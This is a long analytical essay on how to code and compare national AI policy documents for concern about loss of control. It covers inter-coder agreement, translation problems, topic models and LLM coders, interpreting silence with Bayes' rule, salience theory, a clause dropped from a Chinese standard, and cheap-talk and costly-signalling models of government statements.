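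With only 50 passages, kappa is imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval around 0.61 runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.9. Critics also argue that kappa is too low when one answer dominates, and some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. AC1 for the same 50 passages is about 0.87, so a reader who did not know which statistic the researchers had used could easily misjudge the coding. Arnold and colleagues report an AC1 of 0.83 for AGORA, with values for different codes ranging from 0.43 to 1. The overall figure is respectable, but it is not comparable with another study's kappa and does not apply to every code.

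A measure as strict as kappa seems appropriate for claims about loss of control, since what matters is whether the coders can find the few relevant passages. Of the 50 passages, 10 were marked by one or both coders, and only 5 by both.

### When one word means both safety and security

Two coders can agree perfectly and still make the same mistake, for instance because they both rely on the same translation. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean either safety, which in English usually means protection from accidents and unintended harm, or security, which usually means protection from attackers or threats to the state. Translators have to pick one. TC260 is known in English as an information *security* standards committee, while a CSET translation of one of its AI standards is titled *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Both Chinese names contain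 *anquan*. German *Sicherheit* and Spanish *seguridad* also cover both meanings.

Suppose a codebook has one code for AI safety, which includes loss of control, and another for AI security, which covers hacking, stolen models and threats to the state. A Chinese plan includes a promise to "strengthen AI *anquan*", a word that can mean either safety or security. If the translator writes "safety", the coder files the sentence with American passages about systems that escape human control, and the study reports a shared concern. If the translator writes "security", the coder files it with passages on hacking, and the study reports that China neglects a risk that worries the United States. The Chinese sentence supports neither finding. A better codebook would have a third code for safety or security in general, and coders would use the specific codes only when the surrounding text names the threat.

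Governments can also put the same danger under different headings. The Chinese think tank CAICT has evaluated AI models on more than 20 items, including hazardous chemicals. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, it filed that item under "content security", in a subcategory for violations of laws and regulations, alongside gambling and pornography. President Biden's 2023 executive order treated chemical and biological risks as a matter of capability, meaning how much AI adds to what a person could already do with the internet and how far the same systems help defenders.

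A coder who followed the headings would classify the Chinese item as content moderation and conclude that China had no counterpart to the American concern, which would exaggerate the disagreement because both sides worry about chemicals. A coder who searched for the word "chemical" would exaggerate the agreement by reporting that both countries test models for weapons capabilities, when the Chinese test checks whether a model produces forbidden text and the American one checks whether it makes a weapon easier to build. CAICT later renamed the category to something like "bottom lines" or "red lines", so a study that coded headings over time might also report a change in Chinese thinking when only the label had changed. Coders can avoid these errors by recording the hazard, on which the two countries overlap, separately from the framing, on which they differ.

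The codebook for *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) includes a field for whether translated material passed a "round-trip check". This means translating the text back into the original language and comparing it with the source. The check should catch gross errors, but it would miss the problem with *anquan*, since "safety" and "security" both translate back into that Chinese word. A stronger test is to have one person code the originals and another code the translations, then calculate kappa. If it is much lower than the kappa for two people who both read the originals, the translation is changing the results.

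### Why a topic is not a position

Careful coding is slow, so researchers often use software to sort large collections of text. Topic models find groups of words or sentences that tend to go together, without a codebook. The classic method, latent Dirichlet allocation, treats every document as a mixture of topics and every topic as a list of words with different probabilities. It finds the topics that best explain which words occur together. A newer method, BERTopic, uses a language model to represent each piece of text as a list of numbers, groups the pieces whose numbers are similar, and lists the words that distinguish each group.

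When an algorithm groups the text, people still have to decide what the groups mean. In *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis*, Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) applied BERTopic to the sentences of eight European Union documents and obtained 227 clusters. About 14% of the clusters were too incoherent to interpret. Two specialists in EU policy independently labelled the rest, using up to three labels per cluster, and then agreed on a final set of 100 themes. Golpayegani and colleagues call the algorithm's output "topics" and the experts' interpretations "themes".

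A topic model can group together sentences that express opposite positions. It would very probably do this with "Governments must require human oversight of advanced AI" and "Governments must not require human oversight of advanced AI," because both are about human oversight. Many researchers delete common words such as "not" before they run the older kind of topic model, which makes the two sentences identical.

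A topic model can still show what a set of documents discusses, provided the documents are comparable. Golpayegani and colleagues found that attention to AI's environmental effects and to the future of work declined after the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. But the four earlier documents came from an expert advisory group whose mission was to promote ethical AI, while the later ones are a law, official guidelines and a code of practice. Because the type of document changed along with the date, it is hard to tell whether the EU's interests also changed.

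### Language models as coders

A large language model can work more like a human coder, because a researcher can give it a codebook and ask it to apply the definitions. Several recent tests show that how well this works depends heavily on the task.

*Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026), a study from the Japan AI Safety Institute, compared the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute with each of nine other AI policy documents, including Biden's executive order, Trump's AI Action Plan and South Korea's AI law. For each pair, five language models compared the documents on 15 kinds of activity, such as testing models or sharing information about incidents, and scored their similarity from 0 (mostly different) to 5 (nearly identical). All five models received the same instructions, in Japanese, and worked from the same list of activities,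 which another model had extracted from the documents.

The results depended substantially on the model. Semitsu and colleagues found especially large differences on ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and they advise against relying on a single model. They also asked three AI safety researchers to score two of the pairs, the British agenda with Biden's order and the British agenda with Trump's plan. On average, the models' scores differed from the experts' by 1 to 2 points, a large gap on a scale of 0 to 5.

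The experts' published scores suggest more modest agreement than Semitsu and colleagues report. They call agreement high because the standard deviations were mostly 1 or less, but the three experts gave identical scores in only 8 of 30 cases. When they compared the British agenda with Trump's plan on security throughout an AI system's life, they gave 0, 2 and 3. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and works for several coders and numerical scales, is about 0.65 for these scores, slightly below the 0.667 that Krippendorff recommended as a minimum even for tentative conclusions. The experts also saw the automated system's summaries and comparisons before scoring, which may have made their scores more alike. Still, any two experts differed by only about 0.8 points on average, so the models' scores were clearly further from the experts' scores than those were from one another.

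The test was small and used five open-weight models from 2025, which newer models have since overtaken. It also provides little evidence about loss of control, because the list of activities has no separate category for it. The list puts autonomous agents under "Addressing Societal Risks", along with weapons, critical infrastructure and the job market.

In a much larger test on election manifestos, Li and Fang (2026), in *Right Domain, Wrong Code*, had eight commercial models try to reproduce the work of human coders at the Manifesto Project. The coders had sorted 150,000 sentences or parts of sentences, in 32 languages, into 56 categories within seven broad domains.

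| Models and task | Right domain | Right category |
|---|---|---|
| Four cheaper models, 150,000 sentences | 38–57% | 21–34% |
| Four stronger models, 30,000 of the sentences | 53–65% | 31–48% |
| Four cheaper models told the correct domain, 30,000 sentences | Given | 50–55% |

The models did far better than the 3% achievable by always guessing the same category, but even the strongest chose the wrong category more than half the time. They often correctly linked a sentence to the economy, for example, but confused neighbouring categories such as incentives for firms and regulation of markets. Similarly, someone coding documents for AI risk can easily see that a passage is about dangerous AI, but will find it harder to decide whether it concerns misuse, loss of control or both.

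These figures probably understate what models can do. Li and Fang used settings that limited the models' reasoning, and they deliberately over-represented rare categories. The models also saw each sentence without its context. The human codes are not entirely consistent either. Among 590 sets of identical sentences repeated within a manifesto, 161 had received more than one code. Some of these differences may be correct, since the same sentence can mean different things in different places, but others are presumably mistakes.

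Nakamura and colleagues got much more favourable results with a simpler task. They took one yes-or-no question from each of 14 published political science studies and drew 100 texts per study. Thirteen language models and three doctoral students answered the questions using the same codebooks. Apart from one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another. The models also disagreed most on the texts that divided the students, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from ambiguous texts or definitions. But the students were not specialists in all 14 subjects and had not discussed difficult cases, so trained experts might have agreed with one another more.

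The two studies are compatible. Current models seem able to answer a clear yes-or-no question about a short text roughly as well as an attentive graduate student. They are much less reliable at choosing among dozens of similar categories whose boundaries depend on a particular project's conventions. For loss of control, it is therefore better to ask a model one precise question, with examples of what does and does not count, than to give it a long list of risks. Averaging scores across models, as Benoit and colleagues did for manifestos, may also help, since it reduces errors peculiar to one model, though not errors that all the models share.

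CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes a pilot in which researchers compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify more than 950 documents from AGORA by the risks they cover. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* has since extended this to over 1,000 documents, and a systematic validation is still under way. The Initiative warns that the classifications show some "over-attribution of coverage when governance-related language is present". A sentence such as "We will ensure that AI is safe and trustworthy" consists almost entirely of that kind of language, so a model with this tendency could credit a government with addressing loss of control because of a phrase that appears in nearly every strategy.

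### What to ask of a coded comparison

A reader who wants to rely on a coded comparison of governments should look for six things:

1. **The full codebook.** A label such as "AI safety" is not enough. The definition should make clear whether a general promise of safety counts, and how the coders handled borderline passages.
2. **The passages behind each finding.** Researchers should publish them in the original language as well as in translation. Checking even five or ten passages can reveal a code that is too broad.
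3. **Agreement on the code that matters.** The researchers should name the statistic, correct it for chance and calculate it before they resolve disagreements. They should also report how many passages either coder marked, because a kappa based on three mentions of loss of control is almost worthless.
4. **A test across languages.** If the coders worked from translations, someone should have coded a sample of the originals independently.
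5. **Details of any language model.** These include the exact model, the date, the instructions and the settings, along with its agreement with human coders on documents from the same collection. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of AI governance, provides a good example of disclosure: its authors ran GPT-5.4 on 49 complete documents on 7 July 2026, at a stated temperature (a setting that controls randomness). In the codebook for the *Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* study, a low-confidence answer from a model triggers a check by two researchers.
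6. **Results under different decisions.** Researchers should recount after resolving every disputed passage as a yes, and again after resolving every one as a no. In the example of the 50 passages, the number that mention loss of control ranges from 5 to 10. If another country's documents contain 8 clear mentions, the five disputed passages determine which country appears more concerned.

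## Interpreting silence and emphasis

Suppose two careful coders agree that no passage in country X's national AI strategy concerns loss of control. We can conclude from this that X's government isn't worried about the risk only if we assume that what a document omits, or mentions little, matters little to the government. This is the completeness assumption, and anyone who ranks countries by how much they write about AI safety also relies on it.

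### Why a government might leave out a risk

A government that is not concerned about loss of control will usually not mention it, but a concerned government may also leave it out, for any of several reasons.

| Reason for the omission | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The government is not concerned. | It also omits the risk where the subject would naturally come up, such as in a register of national risks. |
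| It has no position yet. | It has commissioned a study or opened a consultation, or its officials call the matter undecided. |
| Another document or ministry covers it. | A law, a security strategy or a technical standard deals with it. |
| The relevant work is secret. | Budgets, job advertisements or official summaries refer to unpublished work. |
| Diplomats want to avoid giving offence. | The government's statements change with the audience, or around the time of a negotiation. |
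| Officials wrote the text to attract investment. | The same government discusses the risk when it writes for other readers. |

China may be an example of a government without a settled position. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, an interviewee said that the Chinese government had raised AI safety as a topic for discussion but "haven't made up their mind on what they think of it". Such a government could mention a risk in one document and omit it from the next without having changed its view.

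A government may cover in other documents what its national AI strategy leaves out, and this is easy to overlook. *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2023) checked 34 strategies for four aspects of managing algorithms: ethics, bias, transparency and trust. It rated China low on all four and repeated an earlier conclusion that China was "devoting very little energy to constraining possible negative outcomes". That conclusion is inconsistent with the article's own ratings, which put China in the top group for AI governance, a heading that includes regulation and risk. China's strategy also dates from 2017, and by the time the article was published, China had introduced binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI (Ng, *AI Policy in China*). Similarly, the article rated Canada's strategy low on everything it measured, although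 since 2019 a Canadian directive has required federal departments to assess the impact of automated decision systems.

Denford and colleagues were surprised that none of the 34 strategies named defence as an industry that AI should serve, even though the Department of Defense accounted for about 85% of US federal spending on AI in 2022. Secrecy may partly explain the omission, as may the fact that armed forces write separate strategies. The coding categories also contribute, because the article lists defence again under public services, and there the group that includes the United States does cover it. Someone who looked only at the industry ratings would wrongly conclude that the American strategy omitted defence.

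Diplomatic and commercial motives are harder to document, because a government that avoids a subject out of caution will rarely explain why. For example, a country that hopes to host a foreign company's data centre has both diplomatic and commercial reasons not to write that the company's models might escape human control. Researchers often cannot distinguish between these explanations using published documents, but they can distinguish between some of them by sending the government a written question.

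### How far silence should change an estimate

Silence is still evidence. Its strength depends on how often a concerned government would have mentioned the risk in that kind of document. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how:

P(concerned | silent) = P(silent | concerned) × P(concerned) ÷ P(silent)

P means "the probability of" and the vertical bar means "given", so the left-hand side is the probability that a government is concerned, given that its document is silent.

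Suppose 100 of 200 governments are concerned about loss of control, so the prior odds are even. Suppose also that 5% of the unconcerned governments mention the risk anyway, perhaps because they copied a sentence from an international declaration. The other 95 are silent. If 40% of the concerned governments mention the risk, 60 of them are silent too, and the probability that a silent government is concerned is 60 in 155, or about 39%. If 90% of the concerned governments mention it, only 10 are silent, and the probability falls to 10 in 105, or about 10%.

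| How often concerned governments mention the risk | Probability of concern after silence | Probability of concern after a mention |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49% | 67% |
| 40% | 39% | 89% |
| 90% | 10% | 95% |

When concerned governments seldom mention the risk, silence barely changes the initial 50% estimate that a government is concerned, but a mention still raises it considerably. A set of documents can therefore be good evidence that some governments are concerned but almost no evidence that others are not. Ranking governments hides this difference because it makes low scores look as informative as high ones.

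The genre of the document largely determines which row applies. A strategy about skills and investment may belong near the top of the table, and a government's submission to a summit on catastrophic AI risk near the bottom. Researchers could estimate how often concerned governments mention the risk by taking those whose concern is known from other evidence, such as those whose AI safety institutes work on loss of control, and counting how many mention it in their strategies. The estimate would probably be too high, because outsiders are more likely to know about a government's concern if it writes about the risk. Silence would then seem more informative than it is.

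Three other points affect the calculation:

- **Borrowed language:** If 30% of unconcerned governments mention the risk, instead of 5%, and concerned ones do so 40% of the time, the probability of concern is 46% after silence and 57% after a mention. Neither result reveals much.
- **The starting estimate:** At the same 40% rate, and with 5% of unconcerned governments mentioning the risk, silence lowers an initial estimate of 80% to about 72%, and one of 20% to about 14%. Two researchers can read the same silent document and still reasonably disagree.
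- **Several silent documents:** Five of them would lower the probability from 50% to about 9% if each were independent of the others. If one ministry wrote all five for investors, the same motive could explain every omission, and the last four would add little.

### Attention as a guide to position

Most strategies mention risk, so researchers often measure how much they say about it. This practice is based on salience theory (also called saliency theory), which comes from research on party manifestos. David Robertson proposed the theory in *A Theory of Party Competition* (1976), and Ian Budge and Dennis Farlie developed it in *Explaining and Predicting Elections* (1983). It holds that parties seldom argue for opposite sides of the same issue. They all favor better hospitals and less burglary, for example, but differ in how much attention they give each subject. Each party emphasizes the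 issues on which voters already trust it, so a left-wing party might write at length about welfare and a conservative one about crime.

If the theory is correct, counting sentences is enough to find a party's position. The Manifesto Project designed its coding scheme with this in mind. Many of its categories cover only one side of an issue. Coders can record support for environmental protection, for example, but not opposition to it. About a dozen subjects, including the military and the welfare state, have paired categories for and against. The project's best-known measure is the percentage of a manifesto in right-wing categories minus the percentage in left-wing ones.

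Critics object that this confuses an actor's position on an issue with the issue's salience, or how much it matters to the actor. Michael Laver and John Garry argued in *Estimating Policy Positions from Political Texts* (2000) that researchers should measure the two separately. Martin Dolezal and colleagues did so in *How Parties Compete for Votes* (2014), using Austrian manifestos from three elections. They found that parties did give extra attention to the issues they were known for. But the theory's central claim, that parties compete through emphasis instead of direct confrontation, failed in most cases.

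Budge and other defenders reply that the scheme has paired categories for subjects where real opposition is common, and that the resulting scores are sensible. The scores place most parties in a familiar order from left to right and capture well-known shifts, such as the British Labour Party's move towards the centre in the 1990s. This is a good defence of an overall left–right score, which averages over many subjects, but a weaker defence of inferring a position on one subject from how much space a document gives it.

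Salience theory partly suits loss of control, because no government favours losing control of AI and differences in emphasis may be most of what a reader can observe. But governments do disagree about whether the danger is real and how much growth to give up to avoid it. A sentence such as "Speculative fears of losing control must not hold back innovation" counts as a passage on loss of control even though it dismisses the risk. Salience theory also assumes that parties emphasise the issues voters think they handle well, which isn't why a ministry writes an AI strategy. Coders should therefore record how much a government writes about the risk and, separately, whether it affirms, doubts or dismisses it.

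Length is also a poor guide to importance. Siddiqui and colleagues note that the United States and China agreed during President Biden's term that AI should not control decisions about nuclear weapons. That commitment takes one sentence to state but is more definite than whole chapters on trustworthy AI.

A low ranking may also reflect timing. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which CAICT, the think tank linked to China's industry ministry, put loss of control at "medium-low priority". CAICT judged the risk very severe but unlikely in the near term, and recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. A think tank's ranking doesn't commit the Chinese government, but this one shows how an institution can write little about a risk it considers grave.

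### Emphasis in 56 national strategies

*How countries write their AI futures*, a recent study by Antoine and Chalmers, applies the same approach to the latest AI strategies of 56 countries. They scored each strategy on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. They didn't rely on keywords, so two strategies could score alike even if they used different vocabulary. From the themes they built two broader measures. "Governance orientation" is the balance between language about ethics and regulation and language about growth and innovation. "Functional emphasis" is the attention given to practical goals such as growth, public services and data infrastructure. They then grouped the countries by their scores on all eight themes.

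| Group | Some of its members |
|---|---|
| Balanced (ethics and regulation) | Canada, France, Germany, Saudi Arabia, South Korea |
| Growth-oriented (climate and data) | Brazil, Britain, Ethiopia, Sweden, United States |
| Balanced (economic and public) | China, Estonia, India, Japan, Singapore |
| Low-salience (ethics and regulation) | Cyprus, Finland, Jamaica, Malawi, United Arab Emirates |

Antoine and Chalmers use these groups to argue against the common view that countries follow an American, a European or a Chinese model of AI governance. Emphasis is appropriate evidence for that argument, because the argument is about what governments stress in their strategies. The groups are much weaker evidence of positions on extreme risks. None of the eight themes is safety, so it is unclear which theme a chapter on loss of control would count towards. Britain is in the growth-oriented group,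 although it hosted the first AI Safety Summit and has a government institute that studies such risks. The United Arab Emirates is in the low-salience group, although in 2017 it became the first country to appoint a minister for AI.

A measure based on balance can also change while a government's view of risk stays the same. Suppose a government devotes 20 pages to regulation and 20 to growth, then publishes a new strategy with the same 20 pages on regulation and 60 on growth. The new strategy is more growth-oriented, but the government has not withdrawn any rules. Similar scores don't imply similar positions either. For example, China and Scotland score almost the same on functional emphasis.

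The choice of document also affects which group a country falls into. Antoine and Chalmers used America's 2025 AI Action Plan, and they acknowledge that a shorter set of legislative recommendations from March 2026 would have put the United States in a different group. They consider this part of the finding, because governments write each text for a particular purpose. It is also a good reason not to assume that a country's group represents its position.

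### African governments in strategies and in speeches

In their study of African governments, Iluobe and Selvan rated attention to safety in the strategies of 13 countries and the African Union, and separately in 35 speeches, press releases and other statements from 2023 to 2026. Nine countries and the African Union have both ratings, so their strategies can be compared directly with their statements.

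| | Safety rating: strategy | Safety rating: speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low |
| Nigeria | High | Medium |
| Ghana | Medium-high | Medium |
| Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high |
| Morocco | High | High |
| African Union | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low |
| Zambia | Low | Low |

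The two ratings differ in five of the ten cases. Four governments gave safety less attention in their statements than in their strategies, while South Africa gave it more. Ethiopia's two ratings differ most. In their discussion, Iluobe and Selvan group Ethiopia with countries that focus heavily on adopting AI, which fits its speeches but not its strategy. They also quote its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed: "Our Slumber Worries Me More Than AI". The remark compares two worries but doesn't show how much AI worries him.

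These differences may arise partly because a strategy usually has room for a section on risk, while a minister at a technology conference may have ten minutes and an audience of investors. Officials may also have copied the safety language in a strategy from international principles. Chance probably plays a part too, because the 35 statements come from ten countries and the African Union, or about three each. Ethiopia's strategy is better evidence of its formal commitments, while its leaders' speeches are better evidence of what they choose to stress, though there are few of them. The results are most secure where strategies and speeches agree, as with Morocco's high ratings and the low ratings for Zambia and Côte d'Ivoire.

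Iluobe and Selvan mainly conclude that African governments overlook structural risks, meaning concentrated power, weakened democratic oversight and AI systems with harmful goals. This conclusion combines claims of different strength. They read every document in full, so they have reasonable evidence that the texts contain little sustained discussion of these risks. Their tables can't confirm this, however, because each safety rating covers both immediate and structural risks, and they report no test of agreement between coders.

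At one point they go further and write that structural risks are "seemingly given no attention at all" in existing policies and strategies. That is too strong, because they also report that Kenya's strategy identifies the power of technology platforms, a form of concentrated power, as a problem. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda also signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warns about loss of control. Joint declarations like this are easy to miss in a study of governments' own speeches and strategies.

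The claim that governments "overlook" these risks is stronger still, because it is about what officials notice. Iluobe and Selvan offer explanations that would hold even if officials had noticed the risks. Disinformation and breaches of privacy have identifiable victims and fit existing regulation, whereas structural risks are diffuse and hard to turn into policy. They accept that "even governments that recognise these risks may struggle to convert concern into action". They also consider the view that safety is a luxury for governments short of hospitals and electricity, and find it incomplete, partly because some harms from AI have already reached Africa. That is a good argument for paying more attention to immediate harms, but it does not establish what officials believe about more distant ones.

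They warn that strategies suffer from "abundance bias", in which governments fill them with aspirations they cannot soon carry out. If so, even a government with little concern may include a section on safety, which makes a high rating for a strategy weaker evidence of concern. They also note that their collection of statements is not fully representative, because it includes only occasions on which AI was the main subject, depends on who was in the audience, and omits some material for language reasons. A low rating for speeches is therefore weak evidence that a government is unconcerned.

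Iluobe and Selvan point out that Africa is not unique in putting adoption first, but they did not rate strategies from elsewhere for comparison. If European and Asian strategies contain equally little about structural risks, the pattern is typical of national AI strategies and is not evidence about African governments in particular. Iluobe and Selvan also suggest that the situation is probably worse in African countries without a strategy. That may be true, since these countries have fewer institutions dealing with AI, but their lack of a strategy does not show that they are less concerned.

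### A passage that disappeared from a Chinese standard

When a government removes a passage about a risk, its silence seems more deliberate. The best-known case in AI policy comes from TC260, the Chinese committee that writes cybersecurity standards. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) told companies to pay close attention to long-term risks. They were to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on dangers such as the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. The passage was therefore relevant to loss of control as well as misuse. It was not in the next version, but the same committee and other Chinese bodies continued to address such risks elsewhere:

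- **29 February 2024:** TC260 released the technical document containing the passage.
- **17 May 2024:** TC260's website carried a draft national standard based on that document, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024). The passage was gone.
- **July 2024:** The Communist Party's Central Committee called for oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI. According to Ng, official study materials treated AI safety as a matter of national security.
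- **9 September 2024:** TC260 published an AI Safety Governance Framework. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* reports that its list of risks included the misuse of AI for biological weapons and cyberattacks, and Ng adds that it covered AI becoming uncontrollable.
- **Early 2025:** National plans for AI standards referred to risks from the most advanced models, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025).
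- **25 April 2025:** The two administrations issued the final standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November. Neither its requirements nor its list of 31 risks mentions biological or chemical weapons.
- **2025:** Version 2.0 of the framework warned that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes.
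- **September 2026:** TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) made "preventing loss of control" part of one of its five principles. In the preface, the committee called for vigilance about whether self-improving AI might develop beyond human prediction and control.

The May 2024 omission more plausibly reflects a change in the standard's scope than a loss of concern about these dangers among Chinese standards officials. If they had stopped worrying, their framework four months later would be very hard to explain. The drafters replaced the whole section of general provisions, not just one phrase about weapons, with an overview limited to the main issues that AI services "currently face", such as cybersecurity and the protection of personal information. In the final version they explained that the standard mainly concerns services able to shape public opinion or mobilise society.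 The February passage also had no concrete tests attached to it, as Ng points out, which would have made it an awkward fit in a standard for assessing companies. The published versions cannot rule out other explanations, such as objections from companies.

The deletion does affect what the authorities ask of companies. Chinese developers must assess the safety of their generative AI services before registering them, and according to Ng, these assessments largely followed the February document in 2024. The standard that replaced it supports the same registration process and lists 31 risks for companies to check, including discrimination, copyright infringement and incitement to subvert state power. It does not tell them to check for models that copy themselves or help to make weapons. Someone who read only the successive versions of the standard might conclude that China had lost interest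 in catastrophic risks. The frameworks cover those risks, but someone relying on the frameworks alone might assume that Chinese companies must test for them.

Keyword searches can also mislead when applied to Version 2.0 of the framework. Its warning about weapons, as quoted by the Carnegie Endowment, refers to "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities", which means the danger that people will misuse dangerous knowledge, not that an AI system will escape human control. A search for "loss of control" would count that passage but miss the February 2024 warning about AI that deceives people and copies itself, which does not contain the phrase.

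## Judging whether a government means what it publishes

In September 2026 the Chinese standards committee TC260 called for vigilance about self-improving AI that might escape human control. Citing that passage as evidence that Chinese officials are worried relies on the sincerity assumption, which is that a document states what the government believes and intends. A government can have good reasons to feign concern or hide it, and careful coding of the text will not detect either. Scholars of economics and international relations have studied this problem for decades, mostly in trade and war, and much of their work also applies to AI.

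### What a government wants and what it asks for

Frieden (1999), in *Actors and Preferences in International Relations*, distinguishes an actor's preferences, which are how it ranks the possible outcomes, from its strategies, which are how it tries to get the best outcome it can. (A national AI strategy is not itself a strategy in this sense, though publishing one may be part of one.) In his example, a firm that wants protection from foreign competitors prefers an import quota to a tariff, and a tariff to no protection. The government would refuse a quota but grant a tariff, so the firm asks for a tariff. Anyone who saw only the request would wrongly conclude that the firm likes tariffs best.

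A government's proposals on AI can mislead readers about what it wants. It may ask for less than it wants because it expects its rivals to refuse anything more. If its companies are behind, it may call for strict global limits mainly to slow down the companies in the lead.

Nobody can observe an actor's preferences directly. Frieden describes three ways to establish them: assuming them, deducing them from a theory, or inferring them from what the actor says and does.

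The easiest method is to assume what governments want. A researcher could suppose, for example, that every government wants to keep control of AI while sacrificing as little as possible. Frieden accepts assumptions like this for some shared dangers, such as infectious disease, but warns that calling an assumption reasonable hides the argument for it. Economists can usually assume that firms want profit, but governments want many things at once, and scholars disagree about which come first. The method is also useless for comparing governments' preferences, because the researcher has already assumed that they are the same.

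Deduction infers preferences from a theory and from facts that are easier to observe than the preferences themselves. A simple theory might hold that firms want more protection as their profits fall. For AI, a researcher might reason that governments without leading AI companies favour stricter limits because they have less to lose, and could predict a country's preference without reading any of its documents. Frieden considers deduction the most satisfying method, but its results are only as reliable as the theory, and few theories predict what whole nations want. One could argue just as plausibly that governments with leading AI companies worry more, because their officials see the most capable systems first.

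Most research on national AI strategies relies on observing governments' behaviour, which reflects their circumstances as well as their preferences. German leaders made many offers of peace in the 1930s, and a scholar who took them at face value would repeat the mistake of British and French policymakers. Observation can also become circular. If a researcher infers from a country's generous funding of AI laboratories that its government does not fear AI, that lack of fear cannot then explain the funding.

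Frieden also cautions against attributing every change in policy to a change in preferences. In June 2026, President Trump issued an order asking companies to let the government assess their most advanced models before release. An administration with the same preferences as a year earlier might have issued the same order because the models had become more dangerous, even though the order looked like a change of heart.

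### Cheap talk

Lake and Powell (1999), in *A Strategic-Choice Approach*, note that actors in politics often have an incentive to bluff, lie or otherwise misrepresent what they want. Economists call a message "cheap talk" if the sender can send it without giving anything up and nobody can verify it. Suppose other governments will invite country X to help write international rules if X says that it worries about losing control of AI. X will say so whether or not it is worried, because the invitation is valuable and X gives up nothing by making the statement. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that X was worried should therefore still think so after reading it.

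This is an extreme case, because X wants the same response whatever the truth is. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses cases where the interests of sender and receiver partly overlap. It shows that the sender will reveal only a range that contains the truth, and that messages can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are more similar.

An example based on the formulas in Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, from a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shows how this works. Suppose X's level of concern is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Other governments want to estimate it accurately. X wants them to overestimate it by 0.1, which would be enough to earn respect but not enough to bring pressure to sign a strict treaty. Two messages can then be credible:

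| Message | X's true level of concern | What others conclude, on average |
|---|---|---|
| "Somewhat concerned" | 0 to 0.3 | 0.15 |
| "Very concerned" | 0.3 to 1 | 0.65 |

If X's true level is 0.25, it would like others to believe 0.35. The first message would leave their belief 0.20 away from that and the second 0.30 away, so X has no reason to exaggerate. Adding a third message wouldn't work, because X would exaggerate on any finer scale. If X wanted others to overestimate its concern by 0.25 or more, even two messages would fail, and others could learn nothing from what X said.

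The model is highly simplified, but it suggests that researchers should not read much into small differences of wording. Whether a government names a danger or dismisses it may be informative, while the difference between "concerned" and "deeply concerned" may not be. The model also suggests that admissions against interest are credible. If a government would gain from seeming cautious but says that it isn't worried, it probably isn't. Whether a statement is against interest depends on its audience, so Vice President Vance's dismissal of "hand-wringing about safety" was not such an admission if he was trying to please AI companies.

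Comparisons can be credible even when general claims are not. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two products and a customer will buy at most one. The seller always wants a sale, so the customer learns nothing from general praise. But the seller has no reason to lie about which product is better, and saying which raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, draws on research of this kind to explain how costless diplomacy can convey information when several issues are at stake. Similarly, a government that wants to seem cautious about AI in general has little reason to lie about whether misuse or loss of control worries it more. How it ranks them may then be better evidence than how alarmed it sounds, unless its audience rewards concern about one of them, as the hosts of a summit on loss of control might.

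Many official statements are more than cheap talk, meaning statements that anyone can make falsely without penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk and verifiable statements at opposite ends of a continuum. "We take loss of control seriously" is close to cheap talk, while "We employ 40 people to test models for it" is much closer to verifiable, since a journalist could count the staff.

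### Costly signals

Governments can make their statements more credible by attaching costs to them. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways to do this. Leaders can sink costs by incurring them up front, for example by mobilising troops. Or they can tie their hands by creating a cost that they will bear only if they break their word, such as losing votes for breaking a public promise. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) adds two more. Installment costs fall due later whatever happens, like the upkeep of a foreign military base. Reducible costs are ones that a government can partly recover by doing what it said it would. Bomb shelters, for example, cost money now but reduce losses if the government goes to war.

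Suppose a reputation for caution about AI is worth 3 units to any government, and a law requiring independent tests of advanced models would cost it 5 units in lost investment. A government that worries about losing control of AI values the extra safety at 4 units, and a government without that worry values it at 0.

| | Concerned government | Unconcerned government |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | +3 | +3 |
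| Extra safety | +4 | 0 |
| Lost investment | −5 | −5 |
| **Total** | **+2** | **−2** |

Only the concerned government gains from passing the law, so the law is good evidence of concern. This is true for any cost between 3 and 7. If the law cost less than 3, both governments would pass it. If it cost more than 7, neither would, and the lack of a law would not be evidence either way.

Quek's experiments broadly fit this pattern. For sunk costs, tied hands and installment costs, people found a signal more credible than a costless one only if its cost was high. For reducible costs, even a low cost improved credibility.

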